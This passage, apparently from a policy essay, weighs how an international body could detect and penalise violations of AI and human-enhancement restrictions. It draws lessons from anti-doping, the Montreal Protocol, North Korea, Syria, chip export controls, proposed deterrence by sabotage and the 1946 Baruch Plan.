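Athletes who need a banned medicine can apply for an exemption. The French anti-doping agency (AFLD) received 283 applications in 2025, ruled 21% of them admissible and granted 83% of those, or about 49 (*Activity Report 2025*, 2026). Doctors can therefore separate treatment from enhancement case by case for at least a few hundred people, but they could not do so for the millions who take methylphenidate for ADHD.

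Leading athletes also have to report where they will be each day, so that testers can arrive unannounced. Any combination of three missed tests or reporting failures in 12 months can bring a two-year ban. The American sprinter Fred Kerley received such a ban for lapses between May and December 2024, though he had not failed a drug test.

Testers use the biological passport to look for the effects of doping instead of the drug itself. They record an athlete's blood values over time, and experts look for changes that are unlikely to be natural. EssentiallySports' *Fred Kerley Gives Drastic Suggestion to Newest USADA Banned US Champion* describes the case of Jonah Koech, who won the American 1,500 metres title in August 2025. Testers took blood three days before the race and six days after it. Experts reported the abnormal pattern in February 2026, and Koech received a three-year ban that August.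 A passport for cognitive enhancement would need a marker as informative as blood, and scientists have not found one. Test scores would not work, because people improve with practice and can deliberately do badly.

### How much doping the tests catch

Worldwide, about 0.8% of anti-doping samples test positive. The share was 0.77% of 256,770 samples in 2022 and 0.80% of 288,865 in 2023, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. AFLD gives 0.78% for 2024.

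Athletes' anonymous answers suggest that far more of them dope than official tests detect. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues questioned 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011 for *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018). The University of Tübingen reports the official test results from the same events.

| | World Championships, South Korea | Pan-Arab Games, Qatar |
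|---|---|---|
| Positive official tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Estimated doping in the past year | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 39.4–47.9% | 52.4–61.8% |

The survey method lets people admit to doping without exposing themselves. In a typical version, athletes use something private, such as a relative's birthday, to determine which question they answer. Two-thirds get a question about doping, and the rest get a harmless question that half of them will answer yes to. Nobody else knows which question an athlete answered. If 46% say yes overall, about 17 percentage points come from the harmless question. The other 29 come from the two-thirds who answered about doping, so about 44% of that group have doped.

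If the estimates are right, and officials tested a typical group of athletes, the tests caught about one doper in 90 in South Korea and one in 16 in Qatar. Part of the gap isn't the testers' fault, because the survey covered a whole year and a drug may leave the body in days. Some athletes may also have misread the questions. Ulrich and colleagues tested many such possibilities and concluded that they had probably not overestimated doping. A 2022 reanalysis by Andrea Petróczi and colleagues, based on a different anonymous method, produced estimates that were much lower but still well above the share of positive tests. Ulrich and colleagues also cite passport data suggesting that about 14% of athletes doped.

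A low rate of positive doping tests is weak evidence that people are obeying the rules, and a high rate can be equally misleading. According to Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year*, 3.6% of India's tests in 2024 were positive, while no other country that carried out at least 5,000 tests exceeded 1.75%. Indian officials attribute this to better-targeted testing. The article is sceptical, but the rate alone is not enough to determine whether they are right. An enhancement inspectorate should therefore run anonymous surveys alongside its inspections to get some idea of what the inspections miss.

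### When a state runs the cheating

Russia defeated the anti-doping system by controlling the testers. An investigation for WADA found that the Moscow laboratory reported positive samples as negative on the sports ministry's orders. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night, and security agents opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles so others could swap in clean urine. Grigory Rodchenkov, who directed the laboratory, exposed the Sochi scheme in 2016 after fleeing to the United States.

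WADA recovered 24 terabytes of data from the laboratory in 2019 and found signs that someone had manipulated them, according to Swimming World's *Seven Russian Swimmers Among 300 Sanctioned from WADA Operation LIMS*. The data still helped produce 302 sanctions against 291 athletes by April 2026, according to Reuters' *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). The investigation reached this total more than a decade after the offences at Sochi.

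From January 2027, a host country's anti-doping agency will no longer choose which athletes to test at the Olympics, according to Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026). Likewise, foreign inspectors, not the national health ministry, should choose which enhancement clinics to visit.

A global monitor of human enhancement could also lose funding when a member disputes its decisions, as WADA has. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that the United States has not paid its dues since 2023 and owes $11.4 million. It is protesting against WADA's handling of 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for a heart drug in 2021 and still competed at the Tokyo Olympics. WADA had accepted the explanation that their food was contaminated. The United States lost its seat on WADA's executive committee because it did not pay,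 and WADA has already cut some research funding. If the United States and China cannot agree on who should judge doping cases, they will find it harder to agree on who should monitor military brain implants.

### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026, a company called Enhanced held a competition in Las Vegas that allowed banned drugs. *Enhanced Games* (Muller, 2026) reports that, according to the organisers, 38 of the 42 athletes had taken substances such as testosterone under medical supervision for eight weeks. The organisers had predicted several world records and offered $1 million for each.

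Only one athlete, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a record time. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 faster than the official record, but wore a type of swimsuit that the Olympics prohibit. Kerley won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, much slower than his best of 9.76, and said he had taken no performance-enhancing drugs. The Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* reported that three winners said they were clean. But organisers counted 14 personal bests by 12 swimmers and weightlifters, according to Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026*.

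The event is weak evidence of how well the drugs work, because the athletes were few, differed in talent and chose for themselves whether to dope. It is better evidence that a ban loses force once banned athletes can compete elsewhere. Kerley earned $250,000 while serving his ban from ordinary athletics, and when Koech received his own ban, Kerley recommended the Enhanced Games on social media.

That alternative may not last. Enhanced lost nearly $62 million in the quarter when it held the Games, according to Cadena 3's *Los Juegos Mejorados*. But it sells testosterone and other treatments to the public online, so the Games serve as advertising. An enhancement body would face companies that, like Enhanced, have an interest in making its rules look old-fashioned.

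### Why sport's methods transfer poorly

Athletes accept drug testing because they want to compete, and those who object can quit without losing any other right. Citizens could not opt out of universal testing in this way. Some jobs might justify similar conditions; an air force, for example, could reasonably ask its pilots which stimulants they take. But such rules would cover only a small part of the population, and the government would be inspecting itself.

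Mass testing would also flag many innocent people. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a forbidden enhancement, and that a test detects 99% of these people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a city of a million, it would flag 990 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so 91% of those flagged would not have a forbidden enhancement. Testers in sport have an easier task because they examine a small group in which doping is probably common.

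Drug testing in sport also protects a contest in which any unfair advantage matters. A student who takes modafinil before an exam may be cheating classmates but does not threaten other countries. The monitoring body would need to find programmes large or powerful enough to worry other states, and testing individuals is an inefficient way to do that.

### Privacy, reproduction and the case for oversight

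Medical privacy protects people's freedom over their own bodies, and it also has practical value. A patient who expected a doctor to report an illegal implant might hide an infection until it became dangerous, and the monitoring body would then lose the best evidence of whether the implant was safe. An inspector checking an implant's software might also be able to read data about the owner's thoughts or movements.

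Control over reproduction has an especially bad history. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws meant to improve the population. An international list of acceptable children would remind many people of those laws, even if it was meant to prevent enhancement. Parents who carry a gene for a fatal disease also have strong reasons to want embryo testing, and clinics use much the same equipment to test for disease as to rank embryos for IQ.

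The argument from bodily freedom is weaker when someone else bears the risk. A child cannot agree to an edited genome, and may pass a mistake on to grandchildren. Soldiers may be unable to refuse an implant that their commander recommends, and employees may feel they have to take a drug if their colleagues do. Some enhancements also bring no collective benefit. If every family selected for height, the tallest children would stand out no more than before. Intelligence is different, since other people benefit from a scientist's discoveries.

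Strict control of heritable editing is justified because it affects people who cannot consent, and practical because it requires a specialised laboratory. There is little reason to police adults who take mild stimulants. For implants, inspectors could examine manufacturers, software and hospitals, and collect the number of operations without patients' names. They could be required to get a court's permission before opening an individual record. This approach would miss some home-made devices and private purchases, but that is a reasonable trade-off for leaving patients alone.

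Rival governments would most fear a secret military programme, which this approach would not expose. With present technology, however, such a programme could not achieve much quickly. If a state selected embryos for a tenth of all births and gained four IQ points each time, that generation's average would rise by 0.4 points, and the share with an IQ above 145 would grow by about 13%. These children would take some 20 years to reach adulthood, and the state would first have to expand its IVF clinics enormously, which foreign governments could notice. Inspectors may have only days to detect a forbidden AI training run, but they would have years to detect an embryo selection programme, so they could work from clinic statistics and leave families alone.

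## What would happen after a violation

An inspector who finds a hidden data centre can only report it. Other governments then have to agree that the report is true, choose a response and carry it out before the forbidden system is finished. The American strategist Fred Iklé described this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Even good inspectors are unlikely to deter a government that expects no punishment.

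Faggella's essays contain no penalty for cheating, and later writers have not fully supplied one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find few concrete proposals likely to influence the leading states. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected, and loses *L* if others catch and punish it in time. If the chance of that is *p*, the state complies when

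*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*

The left side is the expected penalty and the right side is the expected gain. If the gain is worth 100, the penalty has to be at least this large:

| Chance of being caught in time | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 400 |

"Caught" here means that others both notice the violation and respond. If inspectors find 90% of violations but governments act on only half of the findings, *p* is 45% and the penalty has to rise from 11 to 122. Even perfect inspections would then raise *p* to only 50%. Once detection is good enough, a body that wants compliance should work to make a response more likely.

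Because penalties can only be so severe, deterring a violation with a very large gain requires a higher chance of detection. The condition can also be written as *p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *p* is the chance of being caught, *G* is the gain from cheating and *L* is the loss from the penalty. If the worst available penalty is a loss of 50, a 67% chance of being caught deters a gain of 100, but a gain of 1,000 needs a 95% chance. A government that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world would put *G* even higher.

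The condition fails if a successful violation puts the violator beyond punishment. A state whose superintelligence could disable its rivals' armies could ignore their sanctions, so a penalty imposed afterwards would have no effect. Detection would help only if it came before breakout and left time to act.

The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips described earlier would take about 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.9 days after a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing the cluster each day and the gain is again 100.

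| Length of the run | Time governments need to respond | Chance of stopping it | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | None | 77% | 29 |
| 29 days | 10 days | 62% | 61 |
| 2.9 days | None | 14% | About 620 |
| 2.9 days | 10 days | 0% | No penalty is enough |

One run of this size would not produce a superintelligence, so governments would probably get more than one chance. But ten days would be very fast for an international body.

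### Agreements that enforce themselves

No world police force can compel a powerful state to keep a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett has therefore studied self-enforcing agreements, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He also requires threats to be credible, meaning that the states imposing a penalty must prefer imposing it to leaving the violation unpunished.

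A simple version of his model has 20 identical states. When a state holds back, it loses 10, and every state, including itself, gains 4. If all 20 hold back, each has a net gain of 20 × 4 − 10 = 70. A state that holds back alone has a net loss of 6.

Three states are enough to make restraint worthwhile, since each then gains 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop and the deserter gets nothing. With four members, the remaining three would continue after one left, so the deserter would get 12 without restraining itself, instead of the 6 it had as a member. The stable treaty therefore has three members out of 20. If restraint brought a benefit of 6 instead of 4, only two would stay, so a treaty can have fewer members when restraint is more beneficial.

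That result is gloomy for climate change but less so for AI, because two states currently matter far more than the rest. If the United States and China each knew that the other would resume development as soon as either left the agreement, they would not need an outside enforcer. Each would still need to be able to detect the other leaving and have enough time to catch up.

Other countries could enjoy the benefits of this restraint without joining, and some might eventually build superintelligence themselves. Barrett proposes changing what these free riders gain by staying out. If members trade certain goods only with one another, membership becomes more valuable as the group grows, and beyond some size every outsider wants to join. His main example is the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

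### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. A country that stayed out would eventually have had few places to buy or sell them. Richer members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. Its first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, and both had done so by 1992.

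Every UN member has since joined, and members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals. Much of the trade restrictions' effect came from the threat of using them. That threat was easy to make because industry had developed affordable substitutes, so a country gave up little by complying. By contrast, there is no harmless substitute for being first to superintelligence.

The protocol has also survived a breach inside a leading state. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell without anyone imposing sanctions. Finding the source took about seven years, a delay the ozone layer could tolerate. China's leaders would also have far more reason to protect a secret programme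 of their own than they had to protect a few foam manufacturers.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples that showed it had probably separated plutonium more often than it admitted. This was 14 years before its first nuclear test, which gave other governments plenty of time to respond.

The governments could not agree on how to use it. When North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, the UN Security Council asked it to reconsider but did not impose sanctions, which China opposed. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korea had enough artillery within range of Seoul to make an attack extremely dangerous. The United States and North Korea instead made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two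 new reactors.

North Korea's nuclear freeze lasted about eight years, longer than many critics of the deal expected. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council agreed on sanctions within five days of the test, but by then North Korea already had a nuclear weapon.

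Later rounds of sanctions banned most of North Korea's main exports. They made its people poorer, but the government did not disarm, and by 2025 the country had about 50 warheads, according to an estimate by the Swedish research institute SIPRI. In 2024, Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Even a unanimous response can therefore weaken years later if one of the states that backed it comes to want something from the offender.

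### Syria

After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, a US threat to strike and Russian diplomacy succeeded in getting Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators from the UN and the convention's inspectorate held the government responsible. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions that February. In the autumn Russia ended the investigation by blocking the renewal of the investigators' mandate, and it ended the North Korea panel's work the same way in 2024.

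Some responses were quick. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. This did not end the attacks, and the United States struck again with Britain and France after another one a year later. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no vetoes, but they did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, seven years after the chlorine attacks began, and the suspension was a minor penalty for a government fighting to survive.

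The Syrian case is especially discouraging for a body that relied on the Security Council. Syria was far weaker than the United States or China, the weapons were already illegal, and the evidence was public.

### Withholding technology and markets

A body for AI could offer its members benefits and withdraw them from any that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for countries that join their treaty, with sanctions and visa bans in reserve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if breaking the rules hurts a developer more than complying does, careful developers gain a competitive advantage instead of losing one.

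Benefits are easier to withhold from members who receive them remotely. A country that uses a powerful medical AI over the internet can lose access within seconds, but a country with its own copy of the model can keep running it. However, remote access would leave hospitals dependent on foreign governments, so many countries would demand their own copies. A reasonable compromise might be to guarantee essential services even after a violation and withhold only new models and commercial profits.

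This tool is strongest against countries that cannot build advanced AI themselves. It is weaker against leading states, because a leading state that broke the rules would be building something better than what it had lost.

Exclusion from markets would work mainly on companies. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms. Its members would set standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Firms that met the standards could charge governments more and would keep access to valuable markets. As in the Montreal Protocol, the incentive to comply grows as more buyers join.

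The threat of losing customers could deter a firm that sells chatbots to banks. The cartel could do little directly to a secret government laboratory, which has no customers, but it could still deter chip makers and cloud companies from supplying the laboratory.

### Chip export controls

Governments already restrict exports of AI chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The rule followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Southeast Asia, had diverted Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026).

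The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power.
- The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between them.
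- A data centre that takes on such a customer after buying the chips needs permission as well.
- Exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting rules.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. A Chinese company could therefore break the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty without renting enough chips to need an American licence, and the 90-day grace period would be long enough for two such runs. The Commerce Department did not write its rule to enforce that treaty, but the comparison gives an idea of how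 much tighter and faster the controls would have to be to do so.

The larger difficulty is that these controls are already in force, although China has not broken any agreement on AI. In the compliance condition, *L* is what a state would lose by cheating, and a state cannot lose chips that it is not allowed to buy. To use chips as an incentive, the United States would have to sell China more of them if it accepted inspections, and stop if it cheated. Even then, China would keep the chips it had already bought. The threat to stop sales also weakens as Chinese chips improve. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that China makes chips too, and will make its own if the United States won't sell to it.

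China can also retaliate. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out. The obvious countermeasure is to restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire later in November.

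Pressure to lift penalties has worked before. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. It suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China (Cross, 2025, *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule*). A government planning to cheat would reasonably expect to bargain away a penalty when a president is also negotiating over soybeans and tariffs. A treaty could make this harder by fixing the penalties in advance and barring members from trading them for unrelated concessions, though two presidents who both wanted a deal could still ignore those terms.

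### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a faster response. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence or lose control of it, so each would sabotage a rival's dangerous projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks would begin with covert interference in training and could escalate through cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If both sides believed the threat, neither would start such a project.

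MAIM is attractive as a way to enforce an agreement because it does not need a vote, so no veto can stop it. Unlike most sanctions, it is also meant to take effect before breakout.

The threat works only if each side knows what would trigger an attack. One trigger Hendrycks has suggested is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify a war. AI agents already help build new AI, and nobody can say exactly when that will become full automation. A rival would have to judge this from abroad, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues is harder than the plan's supporters admit.

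A vague threat can still deter. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has stated exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would. A state could also use small attacks to show where its limits lie before resorting to larger ones.

It is less clear that sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one made before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In war games that a MIRI researcher had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, which slowed both but stopped neither. A hidden attack might also fail as a punishment, because engineers could mistake the ruined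 training run for an ordinary fault and their government wouldn't know it had been punished.

If sabotage only delays a project, the attacker has to threaten something worse, and the danger of war grows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which data centres become so well protected against hackers and spies that missiles are the only threat left. A government then wrongly concludes that its rival is training a forbidden system at a particular site, and bombs it. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, since better algorithms will eventually let developers do without large data centres. But they do not reject it outright, because an unrestrained race could lead to nuclear war too.

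In a reply to critics, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states would take the danger seriously because a project that escaped control would threaten everyone. Even allies of the country running the project would have reason to want it stopped. The argument is persuasive about states' motives, but it does not settle whether an attack would work or how far the conflict would escalate.

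Delaney's estimates imply about a 25% chance that China would hold back an American superintelligence project. That figure is the product of the probabilities of three steps: China expects superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%), China attacks effectively enough to delay the project by at least six months (60%), and the United States backs down (60%). These probabilities are one analyst's guesses, and the steps are not fully independent.

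The policies that would make MAIM safer also conflict with other aims. Delaney notes that supporters should want data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want them to have the strongest protection against hackers. But weaker protection would also help criminals and spies steal the models. For a body with working inspections, sabotage makes more sense as a background threat that pushes states to negotiate than as a penalty the body would order.

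### Penalties for enhancement

If inspectors find a forbidden AI model, they can have it deleted. They cannot do anything comparable to a child whose parents chose an embryo illegally, or to a soldier with a banned implant. The child had no choice in the violation, and the soldier may not have had one either.

The compliance condition assumes that a cheater who is caught in time loses the gain, but a state that has enhanced its people keeps it, so the penalty has to satisfy *pL* ≥ *G* instead. With a gain of 100 and a 90% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be at least 111, ten times the earlier figure. With a 50% chance, it has to be at least 200 instead of 100. The same would apply if someone had copied an AI model to a place inspectors could not reach.

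Taking the enhancement away would usually be wrong. Removing an implant by force means operating on someone's brain without consent. Barring enhanced people from universities or public office would punish them for other people's decisions and give them a good reason to avoid doctors. It would also help create the divided species that Faggella lists among his scenarios. Sports bans are not a suitable model, because most athletes who take drugs chose to, and a ban excludes them only from their sport.

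Penalties should therefore fall on those who carried out or ordered the procedure. Penalties for a private clinic could be effective without being extreme. Suppose a clinic makes $50,000 in profit from one illegal procedure and has a 10% chance of being caught. Since it keeps the profit even if caught, the penalty has to be at least $500,000 to offset the expected gain. Losing its licence would cost most clinics far more than that. Prison sentences for the people in charge, like the one He Jiankui served in China, would deter those who don't mind losing money.

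Penalizing manufacturers needs more care because their customers depend on them. When the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, more than 350 people were left with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair. Before shutting down an implant maker, an oversight body should make sure another company can take over the repairs and software.

Trade sanctions are more likely to work against a government's enhancement programme than against its AI programme, because enhancement would take years to produce benefits. Members could suspend sales of surgical equipment or genetic technology, with an exception for ordinary medicine. They should lift the sanctions when the programme ends, even if the people it enhanced are still young, because otherwise the government would have no reason to stop.

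### When a leading state cheats

All these tools are weakest against the United States and China. Either could veto a Security Council resolution, and under Scher and colleagues' draft either could block a decision of the treaty's own council. Each can also seriously damage the economy of any country that tries to punish it.

Negotiators have found ways around a veto. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have barred any state from vetoing penalties for nuclear violations. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a "snapback" clause, under which UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Under a similar clause, the 29-day training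 run in the earlier example could finish before sanctions returned. Iran is also not a great power, so its case doesn't show that the clause would work against one.

The United States has sometimes given way to organised pressure. In 2002, it put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the European Union prepared duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, chosen partly to hurt politically important states. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs that December, after 21 months. The stakes were small enough for a president to concede, but comparable duties would not make a government give up what it believed to be military supremacy.

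The remaining response, which Barrett's model suggests, is for the other leading state to stop complying too. In the version of the race in which a lone racer wins safely, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, cheating alone is worth 4 to the cheater, and a mutual race is worth 1 to each. If the states play this game every year, and both race every year after one cheats, the cheater gets 4 once and then 1 a year, instead of 3 a year. If *d* is the chance each year that the contest continues for another, restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which means when *d* is at least one third.

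The threat of a response in kind can restrain even a superpower, provided that both sides expect the contest to continue. It would not deter a cheater that could win outright within the year. The threat is therefore most useful now, and it would weaken as superintelligence came closer and the temptation to cheat grew.

Carrying out the threat would also destroy the agreement. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and after five years of argument the United States withdrew, which left both countries free to build such missiles. An AI treaty should include smaller steps to take first. If China refused an inspection, for example, the United States could suspend inspections of an equivalent site, and later restart an equivalent amount of training. These steps would have to follow quickly,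 because a cheater could use any delay to gain time.

Technology might eventually make the first step automatic. Chips could require a new code every week, issued jointly by both governments, and stop working without it. Either government could then act by withholding its half of the code, without having to persuade an ally or win a vote. But this would also let either government shut down much of the other's economy during an unrelated dispute, and it would not affect chips a state had secretly made without this lock. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring inside chips is still years away, and a lock that could survive a determined government might take longer.

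A leading state could not easily reassure the others by promising to use its superintelligence kindly because, as Delaney points out, the usual international pressures would no longer bind the state once it was far ahead. One suggestion is to train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without this safeguard. Rivals would have to verify the training, and a government might be unwilling to accept such a firm limit on its own power.

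Other countries would find it hard to punish an American violation quickly. The Netherlands could stop supplying chip-making machines, but that would take months or years to matter and would not affect chips already installed. Taiwan makes the processors but relies on the United States for weapons. Americans would be best placed to act quickly. A treaty could require each member to make violations a crime at home, so that an engineer could go to court or to Congress instead of a foreign inspector. American negotiators would notice that this clause would restrain the United States more than China, which has no court that could overrule its leadership.

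## How the body could be founded

Governments could found the body with one comprehensive treaty, the United States and China could make a bargain that others join later, or existing institutions could take on its tasks gradually. Faggella's comparison with the United Nations suggests a treaty, the most ambitious of the three options. Governments attempted something similar for atomic energy in 1946.

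### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly created a commission to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. The United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. Its State Department asked a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to design an international system of control.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the experts assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could operate only safer facilities, under licence. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country could seize most of them if the system collapsed.

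International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. An inspector who found a national plant producing bomb-grade material would not have had to work out its purpose, because only the Authority could lawfully run one. The equivalent for AI would be a body that owned every large data centre. Such a body would go well beyond Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on superintelligence, under which owners keep their chips.

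The experts based part of the plan on the mistaken belief that the Authority could supply countries with "denatured" uranium that nobody could use in a weapon. A treaty that relied on tamper-proof chips before anyone had built them would run a similar risk.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for the experts and changed their plan. He left mining to private companies, under the Authority's supervision, and added severe penalties that no country could veto. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but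 only once the controls were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium | States ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority runs them | States keep them |
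| Penalties | The treaty sets them | Each state sets its own |
| Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

### Who disarms first

Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. If the United States had then walked out, it would have kept both the bombs and the information. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the plan asked it to show both before the game began.

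Gromyko's sequence was no better for the United States. He wanted to discuss enforcing the ban only after it had taken effect, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. The United States would have lost its nuclear monopoly before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, which it was.

States can reduce this problem by moving in small steps. Suppose two states must each bring a million chips under monitoring. If one state brings in all its chips first and the other then backs out, the first will have a million more chips under monitoring than the second. If they take turns bringing in 100,000 chips at a time, the gap never exceeds 100,000.

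This works for chips because a state that leaves the agreement can take its remaining chips with it. It doesn't work for information, because a state that has revealed a secret site can't make its rival forget it. For AI, both states could deposit sealed lists of their data centres and open them at the same moment, so neither would have to reveal its sites first. Either state could still leave some sites off its list.

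### Why the plan failed

In December 1946, the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

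Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American leaders wanted their bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe after most of their army had gone home, and many expected the American monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946, the US government had lost hope of agreement, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

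Baruch also spent much of his effort on removing the Security Council veto over punishing violations, which had little value. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond outside the Council, by war if necessary, whatever the voting rules were. But Baruch had told Americans that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to compromise. Negotiators on AI would do better to concentrate on removing vetoes over inspection, because governments cannot easily respond to a violation that inspectors never had a chance to find.

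Zaidi and Dafoe think that equal military power might have made a bargain easier in 1946. In that respect, conditions are better now, because China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons. Other conditions are worse. Everyone in 1946 had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas AI has caused no comparable disaster. Private companies also own the most advanced AI and already earn money from it. We can't tell from a single case how much each difference matters, but it does show that governments will seriously consider radical proposals when they are frightened enough.

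A comprehensive treaty would also need the consent of 67 of the 100 US senators. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

### A framework with protocols added later

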